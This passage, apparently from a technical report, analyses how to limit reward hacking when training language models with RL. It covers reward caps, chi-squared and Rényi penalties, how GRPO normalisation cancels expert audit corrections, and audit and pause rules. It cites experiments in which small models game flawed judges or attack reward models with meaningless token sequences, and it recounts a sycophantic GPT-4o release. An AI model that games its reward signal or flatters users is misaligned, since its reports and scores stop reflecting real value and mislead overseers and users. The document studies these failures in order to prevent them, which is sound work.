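The clipping failed completely, probably because its limits depended on a running average. Such a cap rises with the policy's scores. Fixed caps reduced reward hacking in a separate test, and lower caps reduced it more. Rescaling by the highest score worked here, but it could fail if scores are heavy-tailed. A single exploit scoring 10,000 would shrink a one-point difference between ordinary answers to 0.0001.

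The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit with PPO came from a more stable critic. Developers who use GRPO should therefore expect smaller gains than those in the table.

A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so exploits still rank first. To combine it with expert checks, the developer has to apply it to both the judge's score and the expert's verdict. On average, training then rewards the transformed true value instead of the true value.

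### When real value has a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a reward can itself make it a poor measure of the goal. Their example is a stock-trading agent that should be rewarded for profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

For example, suppose one strategy always earns 1, and another earns 300 one time in 100 and nothing otherwise. The second averages 3, but with a cap of 10 it averages 0.1, so training favours the wrong strategy. A limit on losses can do even more harm. A strategy that loses 1,000 one time in 100 and earns 1 otherwise loses about 9 on average. If the training code clips rewards to between −10 and 10, the same strategy appears to earn 0.89. Overrating only makes scores too high, so a developer can cap gains and leave losses unlimited.

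The objection applies to tasks where a few outputs account for much of the total value, such as choosing investments, proposing drug candidates or looking for serious security flaws. It matters much less for summarising a contract or answering a question about a fever, where a very good answer is worth only moderately more than a good one. Kwa and colleagues also give an example of harmless clipping. Researchers training agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, which is acceptable when the score is not the real goal.

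The corrected reward can avoid this problem if the developer caps only the judge's score and not the expert's verdict. The mean reward is then still V, even for an output truly worth 100. But with a cap of 10 and a check rate of 1%, that output gets 10 points if unchecked and 9,010 if checked, so most of its credit depends on a rare check. It is better to send every output that scores above the cap to the expert and reward it with its full true value. In the running example's batch of 100,000 outputs, this takes 10 checks at t = 10,000 and 1,000 checks at t = 100. If the budget is too small, the expert can check a random share of these outputs, and the developer can weight the corrections accordingly.

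### Penalising large changes in probability

The KL penalty fails on heavy tails because it charges for the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. The chi-squared divergence charges for the factor itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 ) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

In the running example, training raises the exploit's probability from 1/t² to 1/t, a factor of t. The exploit therefore contributes (1/t) · t = 1 to the sum, however rare it is. The other outputs contribute slightly less than 1, and subtracting 1 leaves

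χ² = (t − 1)/(t + 1).

The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and never decreases as α rises. For the running example, the divergences are:

| Overrating t | KL | Rényi, order 1.5 | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
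| 100 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.06 | 0.998 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 4.6 |

Order 1.5 is too weak for this tail because its divergence also falls towards zero. For an error with the tail 1/t^a, raising the probability from 1/t^a to 1/t keeps the divergence away from zero only if the order is at least a/(a − 1). A tail of 1/t^1.5 needs an order of at least 3. A developer needs at least a rough estimate of the tail to choose the order.

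Chi-squared divergence limits inflation through a short calculation. Let μ be the average error under the base policy. Training changes the average error by

Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · X(x) = Σ Q(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 ) · (X(x) − μ).

Subtracting μ changes nothing, because the differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to zero. The right-hand side is an average over the base policy of a product of two quantities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the square root of the product of their average squares. The average square of P/Q − 1 is χ², and the average square of X − μ is the variance of the error, so

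rise in average error ≤ √( χ² · variance of X under the base policy ).

In the running example, the variance is 1 − 1/t² and the average error rises by 1 − 1/t, which equals the bound.

This suggests subtracting λ · √χ² from the average score, with λ set to the standard deviation of the base policy's errors. In the running example, λ is about 1, and the penalty cancels the exploit's gain at every t and every frequency. A KL penalty can't do this with any single β.

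The penalty on each output is λ/√χ² times the output's probability ratio. At t = 100, the exploit's ratio is 100 and the penalty lowers its reward from 100 to about −1, which is also the penalized reward of an ordinary output worth 0. A KL penalty with β = 1 would subtract only ln 100, or 4.6 points. The training code can calculate every output's ratio without an expert, so the penalty takes effect the first time a frequent exploit appears in a batch. Estimating χ² by averaging the ratios is harder because, at t = 10,000, only about 5% of training steps with 512 outputs contain an exploit, and the other steps give an estimate close to zero.

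### Caps and penalties together

The bound is useless if the base policy's errors have infinite variance, as they do under the Pareto tail 1/t². A cap makes the variance finite. For Pareto errors capped at B, the average squared error is 1 + 2 ln B, which grows very slowly with B. At χ² = 1, the average error can rise by at most 1.4 points for B = 10, 2.5 for B = 100 and 5.0 for B = 1,000,000. A developer who limits χ² as well as capping errors can therefore use a much looser cap.

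The penalty also makes checks on the base policy informative about the trained policy. After 1,000 clean checks, the rule of three limits exploits to 0.3% of the base policy's outputs. The same inequality, applied to the frequency of exploits instead of their size, gives

new frequency ≤ q + √( χ² · q(1 − q) ).

For q = 0.3% and χ² = 1, this is 5.8%. With a cap of 10, exploits can inflate the trained policy's average score by at most 0.58 points. Finding no exploits in 1,000 of the trained policy's own outputs would lower that limit to 0.03 points, so new checks can still give a far tighter limit.

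*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for training on a fixed set of human preferences. Its method is a one-line change to DPO. The number of labels the method needs depends on 1 + χ² for the policy it has to match, whereas for less cautious methods it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The paper assumes bounded rewards, so it addresses reward models with too little data on some answers, not heavy tails.

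### Separate evidence for chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the penalty to true value. They assume only that the judge score and the true value have a positive correlation r under the base policy. With σ_U and σ_V as the standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

(rise in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( (rise in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

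The reasoning is similar to the derivation above. On a standardised scale, the judge score is r times the true value plus a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true value. The chi-squared divergence limits how much of the score's rise can come from the remainder, so the rest must come from true value. If the right-hand side is positive, true value has risen. Unlike Kwa's results for light tails, this argument does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

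In the running example, if true value has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on the error, r is about 0.71. The right-hand side is then zero, which is correct because the whole rise in score is error.

The matching penalty weight is σ_U · √(1 − r²). A developer needs expert checks to estimate r, but the weight is never larger than σ_U, which can be estimated from the judge's scores alone. Setting λ to σ_U is therefore safe, though stricter than necessary. Exploits too rare to appear among the scored outputs would still make the estimate of σ_U too low.

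Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, tuning the weight for each and running each five times. In the language-model test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a small one provided the proxy. Without a penalty, the median true reward was 9.16, down from 16.37 for the base policy. Both penalties prevented this drop, with medians of 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The difference of 0.13 is only weak evidence that chi-squared works better, because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27.

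The other environments were simulations in which an agent takes many actions in a row. There it mattered more whether the penalty applied to the agent's choice of action in each situation or to how often it reached each situation, because small changes in each action can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for instance, training improved on the base policy only when the penalty applied to changes in the situations reached. Chi-squared often did better than KL, but in a simulation of pandemic policy a KL penalty gave the best result, −10.24 compared with −10.68.

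*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by considering the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its penalty uses χ² minus the square of the standardised rise in score, because drift that shows up as a higher score cannot also lower true value through the remainder. When r = 0.71, χ² = 0.25 and the policy shifts probability in proportion to the judge score, the earlier bound guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.21 standard deviations. The new bound guarantees 0.35, which is the actual rise.

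Liu and colleagues also report that, for agents, a separate network has to estimate the probability ratios, and that when it gets too little training, the policy reaches situations the base policy never does. No bound of this kind covers those situations. A language model that writes a single answer avoids this problem because the ratio can be computed directly from its token probabilities. They found no principled way to choose r, and warn that allowing for too many possible rewards makes the policy overcautious.

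### The Rényi guarantee

In their work on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in judge score. They cover tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K, which includes the stretched exponential. For any order α above 1, the average score can rise by at most

C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures the spread of the scores and c depends on α and θ. A smaller θ means a heavier tail and a faster rise.

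The theorem shows that the rise is finite and how it grows with the divergence, but its bound is far too loose for choosing a penalty. For the stretched exponential with θ = 1/2 and order 2, the constants in the proof allow a rise of well over 1,000 points even if the policy has not changed. The errors in this distribution have a variance of 20, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives 4.5 points at χ² = 1.

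The theorem also excludes power laws such as the running example's tail, because they fall more slowly than any stretched exponential. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, fills this gap if the order is high enough. For errors that are never negative,

average error under P ≤ ( average of X^(α/(α−1)) under Q )^((α−1)/α) · e^( D_α · (α−1)/α ).

For the Pareto tail 1/t², the first factor is finite for any order above 2. At order 3 it is 2.5, so the average error stays below 3.5 if D₃ is at most 0.5, compared with 2 under the base policy.

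Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. At order 2, this policy multiplies each output's base probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and never produces outputs below the threshold. An output 100 points above the threshold gets 100 times the factor of an output 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the higher-scoring output would get e^99, or about 10⁴³, times the factor of the other.

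If the limit on divergence from the base policy is loose enough, the best policy produces only outputs with the highest possible score. A cap reduces the divergence this requires, because many outputs share the top score. If 1% of the base policy's outputs reach the cap, a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, is enough. The best policy then produces those outputs in the same relative proportions as the base policy, so if half of them are exploits, half of everything it produces will be exploits.

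### Picking the best of n answers

A developer can also skip training and pick the best of n answers from the base policy. This raises any output's probability by at most a factor of n. With n = 16, the probability of the exploit overrated by 100 rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000, which adds at most 0.16 points to the average score. An exploit overrated by 10,000 adds at most 0.0016 points.

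Zhang and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence of this policy is at most

(1/(α − 1)) · ln( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ),

which never exceeds ln n. For stretched-exponential tails, the rise in score is then at most of order (ln n)^(1/θ). They conclude that picking the best of n does not lead to severe catastrophic Goodhart under such tails. A power law behaves differently, as the expected error of the selected answer shows when all answers have the same true value.

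| n | KL divergence | Rényi, order 2 | Average error, stretched exponential e^(−√t) | Average error, Pareto 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 13 | 7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 29 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 97 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 209 | 1,772 |

The Pareto error grows like the square root of n, but for small n the stretched exponential error is worse. The theorem limits only the judge score, so true value can still decline, as it did in Kwa's simulations.

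### Experiments with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters provided the reward, and a stronger one with 1.7 billion served as the gold standard. Every 10 steps, they evaluated the policy on 128 prompts it had not trained on. To create heavy tails, they standardised the reward and raised its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. At power 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. This keeps the answers in the same order but removes almost all the difference in reward between ordinary ones.

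With a KL penalty and any of these powers, the training reward kept rising while the gold-standard reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold-standard reward rose and levelled off.

The comparison favours the higher orders because every penalty had a weight of 1, and for the same policy, a higher order gives a larger divergence and so a stronger penalty. In the running example at t = 100, the penalty is 19 times the KL penalty at order 2 and 64 times at order 3. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse. When Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty, the difference between the penalties on language models was small.

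The paper also measures the wrong tail of the rewards. To show how heavy-tailed the transformed rewards are, Zhang and colleagues report the average of e^(−0.4r), where r is the reward. At power 8 under the KL penalty, this average rises from 1.80 to 5.77 million. Because of the minus sign, very low rewards dominate the average, whereas exploits produce very high rewards.

In a further test, they added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead of transforming it. The gold-standard reward again levelled off for orders 2 to 10, but they reported no runs with a KL penalty for comparison. A policy also cannot learn to exploit noise unrelated to its answers.

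The most relevant experiment used no artificial tail. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token sequences that need not form meaningful text, and used another reward model as the gold standard. Under a KL penalty, the gold-standard reward rose and then fell as the attacked model's reward increased. At orders 2 and 4, both rewards rose and levelled off. The attack produced unusually high rewards, which is some evidence that real reward models can have heavy upper tails under strong optimisation. But neither reward model was given the prompt, so the gold-standard reward did not measure whether a response answered it.

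### The cost in real improvement

These penalties restrain good changes as well as bad ones. If true value is normally distributed, raising its average by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. A shift of two standard deviations requires 2 and 54, and a shift of three requires 4.5 and about 8,100. Since the Rényi divergence of order 2 is never smaller than the KL divergence, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. The bound on inflation is then at least 148 times the standard deviation of the base policy's errors, which is too loose to be useful.

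The drawback of a chi-squared penalty is greatest when training is supposed to discover something new. Suppose the base policy finds a correct solution to a hard problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The KL divergence is 6.2, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. A chi-squared penalty strong enough to stop an equally rare exploit would also prevent this improvement, because the penalty depends only on the change in probability. A cap likewise treats a correct score of 100 the same as an exploit's score of 100.

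Expert checks can distinguish rare solutions from exploits. Once an expert has confirmed a rare solution, the developer can fine-tune the reference model on it, which raises its base probability and lowers the penalty on the policy for producing it. The developer should add only confirmed outputs, since fine-tuning on an exploit would lower the penalty for that exploit too.

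## Training without undoing the correction

The corrected reward has the right average for every output, but GRPO trains on advantages computed from it. To compute them, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which does no harm, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make an exploit more probable even when its corrected reward is no higher on average than any other output's.

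### What dividing by the spread does to a correction

In a group of G outputs, the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one output has advantage a, the others add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G,

and a must lie between −√(G − 1) and +√(G − 1). For a group of 16 the limits are ±3.87. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that a single extreme reward approaches this limit as it grows. Code that uses the sample standard deviation has a slightly lower limit, 3.75.

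Now suppose a group contains the running example's exploit, overrated by 100 and truly worth 0, and 15 ordinary outputs whose rewards lie within about a point of 0. At a check rate of 1%, the exploit gets 100 if unchecked and −9,900 if checked. Both rewards are far outside the range of the others, so the advantage is about +3.87 in the first case and −3.87 in the second. Its average is

(1 − p) · √(G − 1) − p · √(G − 1) = (1 − 2p) · √(G − 1),

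which is about +3.8. Training reinforces the exploit almost as strongly as if there were no expert.

| Check rate p | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | −99,900 | 0 | +3.87 |
| 1% | 100 | −9,900 | 0 | +3.80 |
| 10% | 100 | −900 | 0 | +3.10 |
| 50% | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that each group contains one exploit and that the corrections for the other outputs are small. The second assumption fails in about 14% of groups, where the expert also checks an ordinary output. If the judge misscored that output by half a point, the correction is 50 points and the unchecked exploit's advantage falls to about 3.5, which doesn't change the conclusion.

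Capping the judge score doesn't help either. With a cap of 10, the unchecked exploit still gets an advantage of 3.6, because the division rescales whichever score stands out. Size-proportional checking helps more. At k = 0.005, the expert checks half of the exploits overrated by 100, which brings their average advantage to zero. It checks every exploit overrated by 200 or more, so those get their true value. But it checks only 10% of exploits overrated by 20, which leaves them an average advantage of about +3.0, so moderate exploits would still spread.

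A group that contains an exploit also gives the policy almost no training signal about the quality of the ordinary answers. If the expert doesn't check the exploit, a one-point difference between two ordinary answers shrinks to a difference in advantage of 0.04. If the expert catches it, the difference in advantage is only 0.0004.

### How far experiments bear this out

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues work out a similar case with milder rewards. They take a group of eight with four exploits and four ordinary failures, check a random 28% of the accepted outputs, and divide each correction by the check rate. They then add up the exploits' advantages and divide by the group size. This gives +0.468 without checks, +0.016 with the random checks, and −0.468 if the expert checks everything, using a target that places exploits below ordinary failures. The same arithmetic at a check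 rate of 1% gives about +0.44.

One-step calculations of this kind predict training fairly well. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this total at the start correctly predicted whether exploits would die out. The weighted correction reduced exploits in the arithmetic task, but the rate there was 28%, which is close to the point where the sign changes, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen at a rate of 1%.

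Other work confirms that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes where training ends up, rather than only adding noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two outputs per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. For larger groups, it calculates that the division shifts the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models with 9 billion parameters landed within 0.01 of the prediction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) studies pass-or-fail rewards with known error rates. It finds that correcting the reward is enough to recover the right average update if the division is left out, but otherwise the method must also adjust for the effect of noise on the standard deviation.

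### Any limit on penalties raises the check rate

Dividing by the spread is one of several ways in which training code limits a penalty. Suppose an uncaught exploit gains t compared with an ordinary output, and a caught one loses at most L. The exploit stops paying when pL is at least (1 − p)t, so the check rate must be at least

p = t/(t + L).

| Gain t | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
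| 10 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The programming task that Li and colleagues used is close to a test of this formula. An exploit there scores 3 points more than an ordinary failure if it goes uncaught and 3 points less if it is caught, so about 50% of accepted outputs should need random checks. The experiment checked 33%. When individual outputs were chosen at random, exploits rose from 24% of outputs at the start of training to 46–56% late in training. When whole groups were chosen at random, exploits made up 36–52% of outputs late in training.

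Their own method used the same penalty and budget rule, but removed nearly all exploits within about ten steps. The expert checks whole groups, starting with those in which the judge accepted the fewest outputs. This works because an exploit would gain the most in those groups. The division gives an accepted output a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are accepted. In a group of 16, a single accepted output has an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight accepted outputs has 0.97. The method also used about half as many expert labels, because the budget shrinks as exploits disappear.

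The size of the penalty also mattered. When a caught exploit got only the reward of an ordinary failure, checking these groups first worked no better than checking random ones. In a group made up of exploits and failures, all the advantages were then zero, so training on that group did not make the exploits less likely. The method also always leaves some groups unchecked, so it gives no guarantee about the policy's behavior on those groups.

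Three other parts of the training code can unintentionally limit L. Gradient clipping scales down any update longer than a set length. At p = 1%, a caught exploit produces an update about 99 times as large as an uncaught one, so clipping shrinks the caught exploit's update. When the code makes several updates from one batch, the PPO-style clip in GRPO stops lowering an output's probability once it has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, which covers about 1,000 steps with a common setting. If the expert catches many exploits in that span, the measure stays fairly steady and the gains and losses still roughly balance. If catches are much rarer, the policy takes full-sized steps towards the exploit and a shortened step away from it when the expert catches one.

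### Keeping the average right

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does this and also drops a length adjustment. In the example, the exploit's advantage is then +94 if unchecked and −9,281 if checked, so its expected value is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proves that subtracting the group average preserves the expected direction of a corrected update.

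A developer who wants to keep some scaling can divide by a number that doesn't depend on the expert's draw, such as the standard deviation of the group's uncorrected judge scores. Those scores are fixed once the policy has written its outputs, so each output's advantage, averaged over the expert's draw, is its true value minus the group's average true value, divided by that number. Groups with an enormous uncorrected score get little weight, but they no longer push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

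A larger pool of outputs doesn't solve the problem. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch so that groups with few correct answers don't cause very large updates. The largest possible advantage then grows with the pool, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) puts it at about 14 for 200 samples. But a lone exploit in the pool still gets an advantage of about the same size whether it is positive or negative, so the factor 1 − 2p remains.

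Robust statistics can preserve an expert's correction or weaken it. *MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation, and one extreme reward hardly changes either. The exploit's large losses then keep their size relative to its gains, and the average stays close to zero as long as exploits are a small minority of the group. Li, Tian and colleagues also limit how much any one reward can count. They prove that with a shared scale and no such limit, a growing outlier must either get an unlimited advantage or erase the differences between the others. The limit protects the ordinary outputs, but it treats an expert's large correction as an anomaly and brings the cap back.

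The developer can correct the advantages instead of the rewards. In a method that Li and colleagues take from Sakib and colleagues, the expert has probability q of checking all the accepted outputs in a group. For a checked group, the code calculates the advantages once from the judge's scores and once from the expert's verdicts, then adds the difference, divided by q, to the judge-based advantages. This makes the advantages correct on average, even with the division by the spread, provided that no later step clips them.

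Unbiased corrections can still reduce accuracy. In the arithmetic task, policies trained with the weighted rewards were 6.1–11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the fewest-accepted-first method, and policies trained with the group correction were 8.0–11.5 points less accurate. A full audit, which the group correction matches on average, stayed within about two points of the fewest-accepted-first method. The loss therefore came from randomness in the corrections. Capping the judge score reduces this randomness and lets the developer calculate how large a penalty the clipping limits must allow. For a cap of 10 and a check rate of 1%, that penalty is about 1,000 points.

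### Before the first catch

Even a correction that the training code doesn't undo arrives late, after about 100 exploits on average at a check rate of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how many loophole answers a judge would reward during a training run, and reports that policies exploited a deliberately flawed judge when the estimate was about 300 over 300 steps. If about 300 rewarded exploits were enough for a policy to learn from with other judges too, a check rate below about 0.3% would often be too low for the expert to catch an exploit before the policy had learned it.

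The exploit also spreads in the meantime. Suppose its probability starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every 20 steps, with 512 outputs per step. By the time the policy has produced 100 exploits, about 120 steps have passed and the probability is 1 in 150. After 1,000 exploits, it is about 1 in 15. If the developer had relied on 1,000 clean checks from the start of the run, those checks would have been correct about the policy at that time but would no longer apply to the current one.

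Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used one policy's answers to learn how to convert a judge's scores into the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5, then tested the conversion on other policies. It held for three similar policies but overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. They recommend collecting a small fresh sample of trusted labels for every new policy, and making no claim about the policy's quality if the conversion fails the test.

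They also tried reusing one policy's old answers, weighting each by its probability under the new policy. This ranked policies correctly in only 47% of pairs, compared with 94% when they scored fresh answers. The old policy rarely wrote the kind of answer that the new one tends to write. A developer should therefore judge the current policy by recent checks.

### Watching a run continuously

Checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch raises the chance of error, because the interval is valid only for one look at a sample of fixed size. With ten evenly spaced looks, it will miss the true value at least once about 19% of the time, and more looks raise that further. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, however often the developer looks and whenever the run stops. Gao and colleagues construct one for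 their adaptive audits, but only for bounded values and a fixed population of outputs. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) allows unbounded values, but requires a known limit on the variance and a mean that stays the same.

Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, drops the fixed mean. Values must not be negative, but they can be heavy-tailed and their mean can change from one observation to the next. For a judge, the developer can count any underrating as zero. In the simplest version of the method, the developer picks a number λ between 0 and 1 in advance. After n uniformly random checks with errors X₁ to Xₙ, the average overrating since the start is at least

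( Σ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln 20 ) / (λn).

Each check multiplies a running product by (1 + λX) · e^(−λμ), where μ is the judge's average overrating on the current policy. This factor's average is at most 1 because 1 + λμ is never more than e^(λμ). A non-negative product of such factors has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and rearranging that bound gives the formula.

In the running example with t = 100 and λ = 0.02, 1,000 checks that catch ten exploits give a lower bound of 0.40 points on the average overrating, which is actually 1 point. The bound typically passes 0.1 when the fourth exploit is caught, after about 400 checks. At t = 10,000, catching the first exploit takes about 10,000 checks on average, and the bound is then only about 0.01.

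The method can detect a problem but cannot show that there is none, because that requires an upper limit on the average error, which in turn requires a cap on individual errors. It also averages over every policy since the start, so if 1,000 clean checks come before the 400 that contain four exploits, the method's bound falls from 0.17 to 0.05. To limit this dilution, a developer can start a new sequence about every 50 steps and divide the 5% error allowance among the sequences.

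### Why the training record is not enough

The two-world argument from Moya and colleagues rules out a reliable alarm based on the logs alone, which a developer might want when expert checks are slow and expensive. They also prove two limits on steering training from the logs when a pass-or-fail judge never rejects a correct output.

Even a developer who knows that exploits exist cannot be sure of finding them from the logs. For any labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or wrong, training would run identically if every label were swapped. A method that uses only the logs therefore gives the same answer about a particular output under both labellings, and is wrong under one of them. So for every accepted output, there is a possible labelling under which the method errs at least half the time.

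The same label swap shows that no method is guaranteed to make exploits less probable without making correct outputs less probable. If a method adjusts each update to achieve this under one labelling, the same adjustment makes correct outputs less probable under the other. This applies to the KL penalty, which limits how far the probability of exploits can move but not in which direction. A method may still succeed on a particular task, and knowledge about the task can exclude one of the two labellings.

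### A correction outside the reward

Moya and colleagues therefore use audits to steer the update itself. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the judge's acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of exploits fastest. Subtracting h could also make correct outputs less probable, because all outputs share the same parameters. So the method first removes the part of h that lies along g:

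h⊥ = h − ( g·h / |g|² ) · g.

The corrected update is g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength. It raises acceptance exactly as fast as before, to a first approximation. Accepted outputs are either correct or exploits, so anything it takes away from exploits goes to correct outputs. The probability of exploits falls, and that of correct outputs rises, if

λ · |h⊥|² > g·h.

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase exploits. The condition cannot hold if h points in the same direction as g, because then nothing is left to subtract.

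The theorem assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy can produce, but partial coverage is enough if the audited exploits point in roughly the same direction as the rest. If the correction is strong enough throughout training, the share of exploits among accepted outputs also stays below a limit. It starts at the initial share and moves exponentially towards a level set by the ratio of the pressure from the judge's rewards to the strength of the correction. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

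The first experiments used small simulated problems called contextual bandits, with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. The researchers could calculate every probability exactly. The judge initially accepted two thirds of answers. Without audits, the change in correctness depended on how many accepted answers were exploits at the start. When 10% were exploits, correctness rose along with the judge's reward. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The projected correction raised correctness and reduced exploits for both a simple policy and a small neural network. Subtracting h without the projection at first reduced both correctness and exploits.

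In a separate test, the audits covered a fixed subset of exploits, from none to all. Exploits were still common at the end of training when coverage was low, but the neural network almost stopped producing them when coverage was full.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The judge checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint was an exploit. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 answers, and the figures below are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

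| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction without projection | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
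| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept nearly all the benefit of full auditing, with 72 audits per run compared with 293. The projection made training faster but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

These results support separate correction terms, but the experiment's conditions were far from sparse checking. Exploits made up 39% of answers at the start, so even at a 25% audit rate, about five rounds in six would include a caught exploit. At 1%, only about one round in 16 would. The code also rescales every correction to about the length of the optimiser's own step, which is another cap on L, so one catch can offset roughly one step but not the 15 before it. Rewards were only 0 or 1, so every exploit was overrated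 by exactly 1 and the experiment doesn't test heavy-tailed errors.

### Doubts without a rule

Expert evidence also needs to inform a decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

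Before OpenAI released the model, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts should outweigh the good results. It released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

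This case shows how easily a large quantity of favourable but biased data can outweigh a few uneasy expert verdicts when nobody has agreed beforehand what those verdicts can stop. It isn't evidence about check rates, because the experts were testing a finished model, not drawing random checks during training. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good. A training run needs a similar commitment, with thresholds set before it starts.

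### When to pause a run

The thresholds below assume a check rate of 1%, 512 outputs per step, and a judge score capped at 100 for raising alarms and at 10 for the reward. A developer with other settings can recalculate the thresholds from the same formulas.

| Pause when | Reason |
|---|---|
| The expert catches two exploits of the same type within 100,000 outputs | At a rate of 1 in 10,000, this has a probability of 0.5%, so the exploit has probably spread |
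| The lower bound on average overrating passes 0.1 points | The bound stays valid however often the developer looks |
| The last 60 steps have fewer than 300 completed checks | With errors of at most 10 points, 300 clean checks are needed to limit inflation to 0.1 points |
| An expert objects to a pattern that no metric covers | A named person must answer the objection in writing before training continues |

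Pausing at the first catch would be safer but more disruptive. If exploits stayed at 1 in 10,000, the expert would still catch about five in a run of 5.3 million outputs. The disruption may be acceptable if a single exploit could do serious harm.

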